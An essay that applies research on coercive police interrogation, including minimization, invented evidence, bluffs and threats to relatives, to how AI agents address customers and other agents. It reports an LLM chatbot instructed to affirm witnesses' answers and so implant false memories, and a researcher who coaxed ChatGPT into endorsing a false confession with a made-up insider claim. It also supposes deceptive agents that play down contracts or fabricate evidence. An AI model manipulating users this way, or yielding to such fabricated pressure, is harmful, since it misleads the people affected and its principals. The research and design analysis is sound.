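Kassin and colleagues quote a theme that the Reid manual offers for workplace theft. The interrogator wonders how anybody with a family could get by on what the company pays, then tells the suspect that the company is at fault. This makes the theft seem less serious, like a lapse anyone might have. The suspect then infers that he will be treated leniently, because people usually go easy on a lapse they understand and the interrogator does not sound like someone who wants him prosecuted. He compares denial, which means more questioning,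 with an admission, which seems to mean only an awkward conversation and perhaps repaying the money. An innocent suspect can make the same comparison, because the consequences of admitting look just as mild to him.

The middle step relies on pragmatic implication, in which a listener infers something that a sentence suggests but neither states nor logically requires. Han (2021), in *Examining Layperson Perceptions of Police Tactics in Suspect Interrogation*, gives the example of a safecracker who "put the match to the fuse". Most people infer that he lit the fuse, though the sentence doesn't say so. The inference can replace the original words in memory. In one experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, people heard that a flimsy shelf had weakened under some books, and many later recalled hearing that it broke. A suspect may therefore sincerely remember a promise that isn't in the recording.

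Ordinary conversation depends on such inferences. If a customer asks for a refund and the shop assistant says that the manager is in today, the customer rightly concludes that the manager can help. Minimization is objectionable because it implies that agreeing will have mild consequences when this is false or the speaker has no grounds for it.

Suspects can badly misjudge the consequences of confessing. Detectives in Wisconsin told Brendan Dassey, a schoolboy whose interrogation features in the documentary series *Making a Murderer*, that it was not his fault and that he had done nothing wrong. Shortly after agreeing to confess to murder, he asked whether he would be back at school in time for a project. His confession is disputed and has not been proven false, but he plainly misjudged what would follow from it. In New York in 1995, three boys confessed to killing a subway token clerk, and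 each gave himself a minor part, such as lookout or "backup". They spent 27 years in prison before they were exonerated.

### What people infer from a transcript

The experiment that began this line of research is by Kassin and McNall (1991), in *Police Interrogations and Confessions*. They took the transcript of a real murder interrogation and edited it into five versions. In one the detective promised leniency, in another he threatened a harsh sentence, in a third he minimized by blaming the victim, and in a fourth he falsely said that the suspect's fingerprints were on the weapon. The fifth contained none of these. Each student read one version and estimated the sentence the suspect would get, among other things. Han gives the averages for three of the versions:

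| Version | Expected sentence | Estimate of how many suspects would confess | Perceived pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 6.00 | 25.50 | 7.07 |
| Minimization | 4.83 | 19.84 | 7.80 |
| Explicit promise | 4.17 | 34.67 | 9.00 |

Blaming the victim lowered the expected sentence nearly two-thirds as much as an outright promise of leniency did, although the detective had said nothing about sentences. Maximization raised the expected sentence, much as an explicit threat did.

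The middle column does not fit this account well, because readers thought minimization would produce fewer confessions than using no tactic at all. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski cite this against the study, and add that it involved only 75 undergraduates and never tested whether minimization causes anyone to confess. They are right that the study cannot settle that question, but the cheating experiment tested how accused students behave, and minimization raised confessions among both guilty and innocent students. The most likely explanation is that readers notice the implied leniency but underestimate how much it appeals to someone who has been accused.

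In a third experiment, Kassin and McNall asked mock jurors to judge a defendant who had confessed. The jurors discounted a confession that followed a threat of punishment. They did not discount one that followed a promise or minimization, and such confessions significantly raised the conviction rate. The subtlety of minimization can't fully explain this, since the jurors also accepted confessions that followed an open promise. People seem to think that an innocent person might confess out of fear but not in response to an attractive offer. Han later found something similar among 290 Canadian students, 81 per cent of whom voted to convict although 80 per cent thought the confession was coerced. A company's appeals team might likewise accept an admission coaxed from a customer.

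Palo Alto University's *Minimization techniques can maximize the chance of a coerced confession* summarizes the largest follow-up, six experiments that Timothy Luke and Fabiana Alceste published in 2020. They recruited 3,363 people online and registered their predictions in advance. Participants read an interrogation in which the detective promised leniency, minimized, or only asked about the evidence. Luke and Alceste separated two kinds of minimization that earlier researchers had often mixed. Moral minimization makes the act seem less bad, for example by blaming the victim. With an honesty theme, the interrogator insists that telling the truth will help, as when the detectives told Dassey, "Honesty is the only thing that will set you free."

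Moral minimization lowered the sentence people expected after a confession by 0.34 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, by making the crime seem less severe (0.40). It did not lead readers to believe that the detective had offered a deal. The honesty theme did (0.60), and 46.2 per cent mistook it for a direct promise. A listener can therefore expect leniency for agreeing because they infer a promise, but also simply because the matter seems less serious.

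This difference helps explain the most troubling result. Luke and Alceste warned some participants about promises of leniency or about minimization as a ploy, to see whether they would correct their expectations. The warnings worked after a direct promise, but after minimization they shifted expectations across the board instead of correcting them where they were wrong. A warning that no deal exists contradicts the belief a promise creates, but someone who has come to see the crime as minor has no belief about a deal to correct. A company that lets its agent play down a contract should not expect a line of small print to correct the impression.

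Han, however, compared four kinds of minimization with an explicit promise and with no tactic, and found that the tactic made no significant difference to the sentence students expected. Only 22 per cent of those who read a version that minimized the seriousness of the crime, and 37 per cent of those who read face-saving excuses, said that the interrogator had offered leniency, compared with 95 per cent for the explicit promise. These low percentages fit Luke and Alceste's finding that moral minimization works without an apparent offer. The lack of an effect on sentences does not fit, but with about 48 students per version, Han's study was more likely than not to miss an effect as small as theirs. On balance, the evidence favours a real but at most moderate effect. In *Pragmatic implication in the interrogation room* (Redlich, Shteynberg and Nirider, 2020), both juveniles and adults inferred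 leniency that nobody had stated.

### Which kinds of sympathy do the damage

An agent can be both sympathetic and honest only if some expressions of sympathy do not imply leniency. *Minimization and maximization techniques* (Horgan, Russano and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the two can be separated. It distinguished techniques that change what a suspect expects to happen after confessing from techniques that do not. In Han's account, the first group included minimizing the seriousness of the offense and playing down its consequences, and the second included expressing sympathy and appealing to the suspect's conscience. Techniques in the first group made confessions less diagnostic by increasing false confessions and reducing true ones.

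The drop in true confessions is unusual, since other experiments find that minimization raises them. Horgan and colleagues also combined minimization with maximization, so the result can't be attributed to either alone. Their distinction is still the most useful one in this literature for anybody designing an agent, because it faults the false picture of consequences but allows warmth. Narchet and others found in 2011 that minimization raised false confessions from 3 to 22 per cent, but a figure like that is little help in deciding what to avoid unless we know which sentences the interrogator used.

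People subjected to minimization may not object to it. In *Minimization, The Trojan Horse of Interviewing?*, Fallon and Snook (2021) had 293 Canadian residents read an interview in which an officer tried to get a witness, not a suspect, to change his account. Depending on the version, the officer used a threat, an explicit promise of leniency, one of four kinds of minimization, or no tactic. Participants who read a version with any of the tactics thought the witness would be in less trouble if he changed his story than if he stuck to it. Yet they rated the promise and all four kinds of minimization as somewhat acceptable and respectful, and assumed that police could legally use them. The title compares minimization to the Trojan horse because it looks harmless but is coercive.

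When an agent nudges a customer to describe a fault as accidental damage, the customer is in a similar position to a witness pressured to change a true account. Neither is accused of anything, and both may find the conversation pleasant, which is why raters tend to miss this tactic in transcripts.

Rapport appears to make minimization stronger. Vallano and others varied rapport and moral minimization in an experiment published in 2022. Kassin and colleagues report that minimization was particularly effective at eliciting confessions when the interviewer had first built rapport. This finding covers confessions in general, so it doesn't show that rapport increases false confessions more than true ones. But it suggests caution about assistants that people already trust. For example, an assistant that has helped an employee with payslips and holiday requests for months has already built rapport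 with her when her employer asks it to find out about missing stock.

### The wishful-thinking reply

The Reid manual denies that minimization communicates leniency and, according to Kassin and colleagues, attributes the impression to "wishful thinking" by the suspect. John E. Reid and Associates' *What False Confession Experts, Defense Attorneys and Academicians Say About the Reid Technique* says the firm teaches investigators that they may minimize the moral seriousness of an act and its psychological consequences, but never its legal consequences. The manual tells interrogators to avoid any "expressed or intentionally implied statement" that the suspect will get a lighter punishment because the offense seems less serious. The firm also objects that the research consists largely of students reading transcripts and guessing what sentence someone else would receive.

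The reply is partly right. Han's participants expected a lighter sentence for a suspect who confessed than for one who denied the crime and was later convicted, regardless of what the interrogator had said. People evidently come to the interview already believing that confessing leads to a lighter sentence.

But a belief that everyone shares cannot explain a difference between groups. Kassin and McNall's readers saw the same case, and those who read the minimizing version expected a lighter punishment than those who read the plain one. Kassin and colleagues add that these readers had nothing to gain from leniency, so wishful thinking does not explain their answers, and that people draw similar inferences from sentences about shelves and burglars. The firm's complaint about students therefore weakens its own explanation. A guess about a stranger's punishment tells us little about how a frightened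 suspect will act, but it is a good test of how someone with no stake in the answer understands the words.

The manual's safeguard covers only what an interrogator does "intentionally", but an interrogator can imply leniency without meaning to, because what a listener infers depends on the words and the setting. This gap is wider for an AI agent, which can learn to play down commitments without anyone intending it. The manual also does not present the interrogator's sympathy as sincere. In an excerpt from it in *Deception*, Inbau, Reid and colleagues (2012) write that many of the techniques "involve duplicity and pretense", and they list sympathizing with the suspect's situation among the things an investigator may have to do.

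American law has moved in the manual's direction. In *Bram v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court ruled out confessions obtained by "any direct or implied promises, however slight". In *United States v. Mashburn* (2005), a court found no coercive promise when an interrogator told a suspect that he could help himself only by accepting responsibility. Talbott (2026), in *Implied Promises in Police Interrogation*, finds that lower courts increasingly see no constitutional problem with implied promises, although exoneration records show that many innocent people confessed after hearing one. Talbott would treat an implied promise like an explicit one whenever the officer objectively communicates that leniency depends on confessing. This standard is easy to apply to software because it depends on what a reasonable listener would understand rather than what the speaker privately meant.

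### A test for reassurance

An agent should be able to comfort people, since many of those it talks to are worried about things that really are minor. A comforting sentence is reassurance if it would still comfort the listener after she learned everything that follows from agreeing, and minimization if it works only because she doesn't know. To check, the agent can list what she would lose by agreeing, including any rights, who will see her answer, and what they may do with it, then see whether the sentence sounds absurd next to that list.

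Suppose a driver has hit a woman's car, and his insurer's claims agent sends her a form with an offer of £900. She asks whether she should have someone look at the form. "It's only a formality," the agent replies, "everyone signs." But the form settles her whole claim, including any injury that appears later. The reply would not reassure her if the agent added that she could never claim for her neck after signing. It may be true that everyone signs, but she will hear a statement about other people's behaviour as a statement about risk. The agent could honestly say, "Most people accept at this stage. Signing ends the claim for good, so if anything still hurts, see a doctor first." If the form only confirmed her address, the agent could truthfully say, "It's a formality, and it doesn't affect your claim," and would have no reason to withhold that reassurance.

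Suppose a shop assistant's till was £60 short on Friday. Her employer's HR assistant writes, "Honestly, on those wages, everybody borrows a bit before payday. Just put down that you meant to pay it back and we can all move on." Company policy is to dismiss anyone who admits taking cash. She may have miscounted the change, but confessing to something small and forgivable looks like the quickest way to end an unpleasant conversation. An honesty theme would be no better. "Being upfront is what will help you here" sounds like good advice, but it closely resembles the wording that nearly half of Luke and Alceste's readers took for a promise.

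The permitted version can be just as warm: "I know it's upsetting to be asked about this, and tills come up short for plenty of innocent reasons. Your answer will go to the area manager, who can dismiss staff for taking cash. What do you remember about closing up on Friday?" The sympathy is about being questioned, which is unpleasant whether or not she took the money, and it implies nothing about what will happen if she did. The open question lets her say she miscounted. The employer may get fewer admissions this way, but the wider evidence on information-gathering interviews gives no reason to expect fewer true ones.

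In sales, minimization usually means understating the commitment. A man hesitates over a fitness app, and its agent tells him, "It's just a little trial, you're not committing to anything." After 14 days the trial becomes a 12-month contract at £45 a month, or £540 in all. An honest agent would say, "The first 14 days are free and you can cancel in the app. After that you're signed up for a year at £45 a month." A customer who wants the app may find that reassuring too, because he learns exactly how long he has to change his mind. The agent may also say that £45 is less than he now pays his gym, if that is true, because he can check the comparison and it will still be true after he reads the terms.

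The test is for choosing what to say. It does not permit an agent to minimize first and disclose afterwards, because the warnings Luke and Alceste tested failed. If the terms of the contract would contradict "just a little trial", the agent should drop the phrase. Stating the terms in the next sentence may leave the impression in place.

Sometimes the agent doesn't know what will follow, as when the HR assistant has no idea how strict this area manager is. Full disclosure then includes saying so. "I'm sure they'll be understanding" would be false, because the assistant isn't sure. "I don't know what they'll decide" is less comforting, but the employee needs to know it before she answers. Interrogators are often in the same position. In most cases a prosecutor or judge will decide the sentence, so an interrogator who offers an excuse that implies leniency is predicting someone else's decision.

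Sympathy may have no effect between two AI agents, but playing down a term's seriousness can still matter. A supplier's agent might describe an exclusivity clause to a buyer's agent as "standard wording that nobody enforces." The experiments tested people, so they don't show how readily a model would accept this. If the buyer's agent does accept it, the clause binds the buyer, who never saw the message. The supplier's agent can pass the test by stating what the clause forbids and for how long and, if the supplier really doesn't intend to enforce it, by offering to remove it.

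## Maximization, false evidence and bluffs

Interrogators use minimization to make agreeing look harmless and maximization to make refusing look pointless. They can maximize by exaggerating how serious the matter is, inventing proof, or bluffing that proof is on its way, and each of these changes a different belief. "Judges are hard on people who lie about this" makes denial seem riskier without making any claim about the facts. A suspect who believes "Your fingerprints are on the safe" has to explain how they got there. "We've sent the safe off for fingerprinting" doesn't indicate what the laboratory will find, so an innocent suspect may be glad to hear it. Researchers have seldom tested exaggeration on its own, and most of the evidence of harm concerns invented proof and bluffs.

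### How a suspect comes to doubt his own memory

A confident accusation shows the suspect that the interrogator has made up his mind. If the interrogator then cuts off every denial, an innocent suspect learns that telling the truth won't help him. Kassin and colleagues describe interrogators using a sense of inevitability to drive the suspect to despair. A confession at this point would be compliant, meaning that he still knows he is innocent. Invented evidence can make him doubt even that, because he has to reconcile having no memory of the crime with the police's claim to have proof that he did it.

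The suspect could decide that the police are lying, but many people assume that police may not lie about evidence. That is true in much of the world, though the United States Supreme Court has allowed such lies since *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969). A suspect who trusts the evidence can only conclude that his memory is wrong. In 1982, Gisli Gudjonsson and a colleague described this state, now called memory distrust, in which a person loses so much confidence in his memory that he relies on what others tell him.

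A suspect who believes false evidence against him then has to explain why he can't remember the crime. Gary Gauger found his parents dead on the family farm in Illinois. Detectives told him, falsely, that there were blood-soaked clothes in his bedroom and that he had failed a polygraph test, and he concluded that he must have killed them during an alcoholic blackout. He spent five years in prison for a crime that two members of a motorcycle gang had committed. In a murder case in Beatrice, Nebraska, a police psychologist suggested to the suspects that they had repressed their memories. DNA cleared them 20 years later, but two of them still had vivid "memories" of the killing.

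Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood and called for help. For several hours he denied attacking them. The lead detective then told him that his father had regained consciousness in hospital and named him as the attacker. In fact his father was still in a coma and died soon afterwards. Tankleff broke down and confessed. He quickly took it back, but he was not exonerated until 18 years later.

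The lie probably drew much of its force from the detective's choice of witness. A suspect can dismiss a laboratory result as a mix-up, but Tankleff's father had been there and had no reason to accuse his son falsely. Tankleff began to wonder whether he had blacked out. The detective exploited Tankleff's trust in his father but did not threaten the father, so this was not a collateral threat. An assistant with access to a family's shared account could exploit the same kind of trust by falsely telling a man, "Your daughter has already confirmed that you agreed to this."

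Asking somebody else can protect a person against a lie only if the other person isn't in on it. In Israel, detectives told Roman Zadorov that they had found a murdered girl's blood on his toolbox and clothing. That night he asked his cellmate, who was an undercover detective, whether police could make up evidence, and the man told him they wouldn't. Zadorov confessed, and a court only recently overturned his conviction. A customer who checks an agent's claim with another of the same company's chatbots is no better protected if both rely on the same false record.

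### Experiments with invented proof

Kassin and Kiechel's *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996) introduced the computer-crash experiment. Students typed letters that another student, who was working for the researchers, read aloud. When accused of crashing the computer by pressing a forbidden key, all of them at first denied it. But 48 per cent signed a confession when the reader said she had seen nothing, compared with 94 per cent when she claimed to have seen them hit the key.

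The researchers also varied the typing speed, which affected how sure students could be of which keys they had hit. All the students who typed fast and then heard the false witness signed the confession, and 65 per cent later told a supposed stranger that they had hit the key. How well people remember what they did seems to matter a good deal. The false eyewitness in the broken-lamp experiment may have got no confessions because people know whether they have broken a lamp, whereas they can hit a key without noticing.

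Most disputes between a customer and a company are more like the key. People have a poor memory of whether they ticked a box in April or what an adviser told them on the phone, so they put up little resistance to an invented record.

Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, tested whether seeing false evidence affects people differently from only hearing about it. They filmed 30 British students playing a quiz in which they took toy money from a bank for right answers and returned it for wrong ones. Over the next two or three hours, the researchers edited some of the recordings, replacing the green tick on the student's screen with a red cross so that the student appeared to take money after a wrong answer. When the students came back, the experimenter accused all of them of doing this and said a video proved it, but showed the video to only half. In a second experiment, with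 30 more students, the researchers made the charge less believable by accusing each student of three such thefts.

| | Signed | Fully believed it | Believed it at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft, heard about the video | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| One theft, saw the video | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Three thefts, heard about the video | 93% | 13% | 60% |
| Three thefts, saw the video | 93% | 73% | 87% |

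We can learn little from the signatures, because every accusation mentioned a video, leaving no baseline, and signing cost a student only a £6 fee that the professor was supposedly likely to refuse anyway. The students' beliefs are more interesting because they revealed them in a waiting room to someone they took for another participant. When the accusation became less plausible, full belief fell from nine students in 15 to two among those who had only heard about the video, but belief did not fall among those who had seen it. Asked whether they remembered taking the money, one student replied, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." The groups are small and the comparison runs across two experiments, but it looks as if a picture can make an unlikely story believable, whereas a spoken claim has to be plausible already.

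Nash and Wade needed editing software and a couple of hours for each clip. An agent with an image generator could fake a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep while the customer is still typing. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) found that images and videos edited with AI can also implant false memories.

### Why a bluff moves innocent people

In theory, a bluff should separate the guilty from the innocent. A thief who hears that a camera filmed him expects to be caught, so he may as well confess, while an innocent person has nothing to fear from the film. The Reid manual argues that it is absurd to think an innocent suspect would trust made-up evidence over his own knowledge of his innocence.

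Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin tested this in three experiments published in 2011. They first repeated the computer crash. The experimenter told some students that a server in another room had recorded every keystroke, but that she couldn't check the record until she found her professor, who had the password. Without this bluff or a witness, 27 per cent of students signed a confession. The bluff raised this to 87 per cent, at least as high as the 79 per cent who signed after a false eyewitness. Each group had only 13 to 15 students, but in a second experiment the bluff again raised confessions significantly, to 74 per cent.

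No one in the second experiment came to believe they had pressed the key. Three-quarters of those who signed after the bluff mentioned the recording as a reason, typically because they expected it to clear them. The manual is therefore right that innocent people trust their own knowledge over the supposed evidence, but it is wrong about how they act, because that trust made signing seem safe.

In the third experiment, the researchers accused students of cheating and told some of them that a hidden camera had filmed the session, though the technician who could retrieve the file was hours away. None of the innocent students confessed without the bluff, but half did with it. Among guilty students, the rate rose only from 87 to 93 per cent. Diagnosticity after the bluff was 1.86, but the experiment couldn't show whether bluffs help to catch guilty students, because so many of them confessed without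 one. Most of the innocent students who refused to sign also cited the recording, but as a reason to hold out, so the bluff helped some people resist. The experimenter also told students who hesitated that they obviously wouldn't be in trouble if the film cleared them, and some of the effect may come from that assurance.

John E. Reid and Associates' *Research Review* objects that no authority on interrogation recommends the scenario Perillo and Kassin created, and repeats the firm's general complaint about laboratory research. But the idea for the experiments came from real confessions. During an interrogation about a rape and murder, police told Jeffrey Deskovic that DNA from the scene was being sent for testing. He confessed, and later explained, "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end." The test excluded him, but a jury convicted him anyway, and he spent 16 years in prison.

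Innocent people show the same misplaced trust earlier in the process. In a mock-crime experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, 81 per cent of innocent participants waived their right to silence, compared with 36 per cent of guilty ones. The innocent participants who waived it mostly said they did so because they had nothing to hide.

The police who questioned Deskovic had the DNA, and the laboratory tested it, so they weren't bluffing. His case suggests that truthfully telling an innocent person that a check is coming can lead them to confess, just as a bluff can, so honesty about the check is not enough. The danger is in asking for a confession before the result is in. Radley Balko points out in The Intercept that a confession may also end the inquiry the suspect was counting on, because police who have one sometimes never collect or test the DNA.

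### Chatbots that plant false details

Software can give people false information about their own experience without accusing them of anything. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

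Some people answered these questions in a written survey and others in a chat with a scripted "AI police chatbot". A third group got a chatbot that ran on a language model and had instructions to agree with the witness and reinforce each answer. If a witness accepted the car, the chatbot told them that they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. The researchers then counted how many of the five false details each person remembered:

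| | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot with a language model | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The often-quoted figure of 36.4 per cent is the average share of planted details that took hold (1.82 out of five), not the share of people misled. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey. The extra damage evidently came from the feedback, in which a supposed police system confirmed something without any basis. People who got this feedback were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who weren't questioned. Over the week their errors stayed level while everyone else's tended to rise, so they went from making more than three times as many errors as the unquestioned group to fewer than twice as many.

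The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when researchers write the leading questions and tell it to agree. It doesn't show how often ordinary assistants do this, though an assistant that habitually agrees with its users wouldn't need to be told to agree.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding, but it comes from much the same team, so it is not an independent replication. In this study, 180 people read a news article, and some then read an AI-written summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, either of which could be honest or could mix in false points. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which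 may have been due to chance. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in what they recalled, whereas in the robbery experiment false memories came with more confidence. This might be because the police chatbot praised people's answers, while the later one slipped errors into a discussion. If so, users could come away either too sure of a false memory or unsure of a true one.

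Psychologists disagree about how easy it is to plant an entire false memory. In a 2023 replication of a well-known study, researchers suggested to adults that they had once got lost in a shopping mall as children, and put the rate of false memories at 35 per cent. But according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, a reanalysis of the same data found that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory, and that many had recalled real events or expressed serious doubt. Chan and colleagues planted only a wrong detail about an event people had watched, but one wrong detail can decide a contract dispute.

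A chatbot can also be a good interviewer. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) built one that asked witnesses brief, systematic questions soon after an event, and those witnesses remembered the event better in a later interview.

### A confession from ChatGPT

In 2026 Paul Heaton, who directs research at a criminal justice centre at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, spent a weekend trying Reid tactics on ChatGPT. As The Intercept reports, he accused it of hacking his email and sending text messages to his contacts. He first tried bargaining, telling it that things would go better if it confessed. ChatGPT kept answering, correctly, that it could not have done this. Heaton then claimed that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him about a flaw in the code that made the hacking possible. ChatGPT became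 less certain; it maintained that the accusation was impossible but could not disprove what he said. He drafted a confession and adjusted the wording until ChatGPT would endorse it. The final version stated that OpenAI's investigation had found one of its systems responsible, and continued, "I accept this conclusion".

This is one informal demonstration, and Balko does not say which version of the model Heaton used or how many attempts he made. Kassin drew a large conclusion from it: "If ChatGPT can be induced into a false confession, then who isn't vulnerable?" He reasoned that the software doesn't feel the stress or fatigue that wears people down. But an innocent person usually remembers not having committed the crime, which helps them resist, while a chat session has no record of what OpenAI's other systems have been doing. If OpenAI really had investigated and found a flaw, accepting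 its conclusion would have been sensible.

The failure of bargaining doesn't carry over to people either. ChatGPT had no job, fee or freedom to lose, so Heaton had little to bargain with. Students do have something to lose, and the deal in the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues did increase confessions. Heaton's exchange can't show which tactics work best on humans, or that anyone would give in to the lie that worked on ChatGPT. It does suggest testing similar lies on agents that act for somebody. A purchasing agent that accepts a made-up message from head office could commit its principal to a bad contract without being under any stress.

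### What an agent may claim

An agent must be able to discuss evidence, since people ordinarily change each other's minds by presenting relevant facts. But it must not invent facts, overstate its confidence in them, or use them to make the other party distrust a memory that may be correct.

| Not allowed | Allowed, if true |
|---|---|
| "We have a recording of you agreeing to this." There is no recording. | "The account notes mention a call on 3 May. I don't have a recording of it." |
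| "Another buyer has offered £8,000." Nobody has. | "My client won't sell for less than £7,000." |
| "This price ends at midnight." It will be the same tomorrow. | "Our prices change on 1 June, and I don't know what the new one will be." |
| "Our policy rules out refunds on opened items." No such policy exists. | "I can't find a policy on opened items, so I'll ask someone who can decide." |
| "Our lawyers have confirmed that you're liable." Nobody has asked them. | "I read clause 9 as making you liable, but no lawyer has looked at it." |
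| "This is an extremely serious breach." The car came back two hours late. | "You returned the car two hours late, and the charge for that is £18." |
| "You're misremembering." | "The contract you signed gives a different figure. Here's the page." |

The confession experiments did not involve invented rival bids, sales deadlines or company policies, but these belong with false evidence because they work in a similar way. The listener gives in to a false claim that she usually can't check. A false deadline does additional harm by taking away time she might have used to check. Invented policy and invented authority make arguing look futile, much as an interrogator does by refusing to hear a denial.

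A language model can also make up a policy by mistake. The customer still goes away without her refund, even if the agent didn't mean to deceive her, so the rule should forbid an agent to lie and also require it to have a source for what it asserts.

Overstated certainty is the easiest of these faults to commit with real evidence. Suppose an insurer's software flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 2 per cent of honest ones, and one claim in a hundred is fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, it will flag 90 fraudulent and 198 honest ones, so only 31 per cent of flagged claims are fraudulent. An agent that tells each flagged claimant "Our system has confirmed fraud" presents a genuine flag as proof, and the statement is false for most of them. Police did something similar when they told Peter Reilly that the polygraph was infallible. The agent could instead write, "Our software picked out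 your claim for a check. It often picks out honest claims, so I'd like to see the repair bill."

Correcting someone's memory can prevent harm. Suppose a woman tells her home assistant that she hasn't had her evening tablet and is about to take one. If the dispenser opened at 8.02, the assistant should tell her so, because a second dose could be dangerous. It should also say what it doesn't know and give her something to check: "The dispenser opened at 8.02 and one tablet is gone. I can't tell whether you swallowed it. Is it still on the table?" Saying "You've already taken it, you're getting forgetful" would go beyond the evidence, and if she hears such things often, she may stop trusting her memory even when it is right.

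If a check is still pending, the agent should wait for the result before asking for an admission or a payment. A car hire firm's agent might tell a driver, "We'll look at the car park footage next week. For now, just accept the £300 damage charge." A driver who knows he didn't scratch the car may well accept, expecting the footage to clear him. But if accepting closes the case, nobody will look at the footage. If the firm really will review it, the agent can say so and add that the driver doesn't have to accept or pay anything before then.

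None of this requires an agent to reveal everything it knows. A buyer's agent with no other quotes can decline to discuss them, and it can ask for a lower price without giving a reason. But it can't say "You're not the only supplier we're talking to" when it is talking to no one else, or hint at the same thing in words chosen to be technically true. If a buyer's agent does have a competing quote and the seller's agent asks to see it, the buyer's agent can send it with the other supplier's name removed.

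## Threats, including threats to family and other third parties

A threat can be sincere, so a rule against inventing evidence does not prevent it. Suppose a letting agency's assistant tells a tenant, "Drop the complaint about the damp, or we'll give you a bad reference." The agency may mean it. The assistant's statement is a conditional threat, which says that the speaker will cause harm unless the listener complies. If the harm would fall on someone else, such as a relative or a colleague, it is a collateral threat. A warning, by contrast, is a true statement about a consequence that the speaker did not create to gain leverage.

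Wording alone often can't distinguish a threat from a warning. "If you don't pay by Friday, your power will go off" is a warning from a neighbour who has seen the notice on the door, but a threat from a supplier's agent that picked Friday because the customer has a baby and the weekend will be cold. The difference depends on whether the consequence is real, who controls it, and whether somebody created it to gain leverage.

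### Three hard cases

A builder's agent is chasing an unpaid invoice for £4,000 and tells the customer, "We will sue." Read literally, this is a conditional threat, because the builder would bring about the consequence. If the builder has decided to sue, though, it is fairer to call it a warning, because the builder could have gone to court before the conversation began, and someone who owes money isn't entitled to be left alone about it. The agent could say, "If the invoice is still unpaid on 14 June, my client will file a claim. If you think the work was faulty, tell me what was wrong." If the builder hasn't decided to sue, the statement is false, and debt-collection law may also forbid it.

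Now suppose the customer has posted a bad review, and the agent says the builder will sue over the invoice unless she deletes the review. The lawsuit would still be lawful, but the builder is using the threat of it to get something unrelated to the debt. Blackmail has the same structure. It may be legal to reveal a man's affair and legal to ask him for money, but offering silence in exchange for the money can still be a crime.

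"Your account will close on Friday" is a warning if a bank closes every account that has been idle for two years and the customer can keep hers by logging in. The same sentence is harder to classify when a photo-storage company's agent says it to a man who is hesitating over a more expensive plan. The agent may have no power to keep his account open, but the company does, so we have to ask whether the principal controls the outcome as well as whether the agent does. Otherwise any company could turn its threats into warnings by writing them into a policy and giving its agent no discretion.

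A useful check for leverage is whether the company would still want the consequence if it changed nobody's mind. A company that loses money on its old plan would want to end it even if no customer upgraded. It would gain very little from deleting eight years of photographs the same day instead of letting people download them first, so the deletion is probably meant to make refusal painful. The check is too strict for penalties both sides accepted in advance. A late fee exists only to influence behaviour, but reminding a customer of a fair one in her contract is a warning.

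The third case is a landlord's agent writing to a mother who is behind with the rent: "Your children could lose their home." This may be true, but the landlord decides whether to seek an eviction, and the mother already knows her children live with her. Mentioning them only adds fear. The agent could give her all the facts without doing so: "If we haven't agreed a repayment plan by 30 June, the landlord will ask the court for possession. A judge decides, and you can get free advice before then." A debt adviser working for the mother could reasonably mention the children, for instance to tell her that families get priority for emergency housing, because the mother could use that information and the adviser isn't the one seeking the eviction.

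### Why threats to relatives are so strong

People can choose to accept harm to themselves, but they can't easily make that choice for a child or a sick parent. A suspect who would risk prison to defend his innocence may not be willing to risk his wife's arrest. A threat to arrest her turns his care for her into a reason to give in, so such threats work better on people who treat those close to them well.

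An innocent father also loves his children as much as a guilty one does, so we should expect the threat to make either of them give way, and the resulting confession is weak evidence of guilt. An innocent suspect may believe that the truth will eventually clear him, but he may still confess to keep his daughter from being taken into care that night.

Many people confess falsely to protect others, even when no interrogator suggests it. Among young detainees who reported a false confession, about half had confessed for this reason. By threatening a relative, an interrogator can create the same motive in suspects who would otherwise have had no need to protect anyone.

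Being able to leave offers little protection against threats. A customer can end a conversation that is making her miserable, but if an agent has threatened to report her brother to his employer, leaving may prompt it to do so. Her brother isn't in the conversation, so he can't tell her that he would rather take the risk.

Nobody has measured how much stronger a threat to a third party is than one aimed at the listener, and an experiment would be hard to design ethically. Researchers can tell a student that a professor is annoyed, but they can't threaten to have her children taken away. Studies that use written transcripts avoid this problem, and in one of them mock jurors discounted a confession that followed a threat of punishment. However, that result shows how threats look to outsiders, who have nobody to protect. The case that threats to third parties are especially dangerous therefore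 rests on real interrogations, the law and the reasoning above.

### Two confessions in the Supreme Court

The leading U.S. Supreme Court case on threats to children is *Lynumn v. Illinois* (1963). In January 1959, three Chicago police officers arrested James Zeno for possessing narcotics and told him they would go easy on him if he set somebody up. He telephoned Beatrice Lynumn and went to her flat while the officers waited downstairs. When he came out with a package of marijuana, they arrested her. She said he had only come to repay a loan.

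Lynumn was a widow with children aged three and four, and had never been arrested before. She testified that the officers told her she could get ten years in prison, that her children would go to strangers, and that she had better do as the officers said if she wanted to see her children again. "I said I would say anything they wanted me to say," she told the court. She then admitted giving Zeno the package. At trial she said the admission was false, but the judge convicted her and sentenced her to between ten and eleven years.

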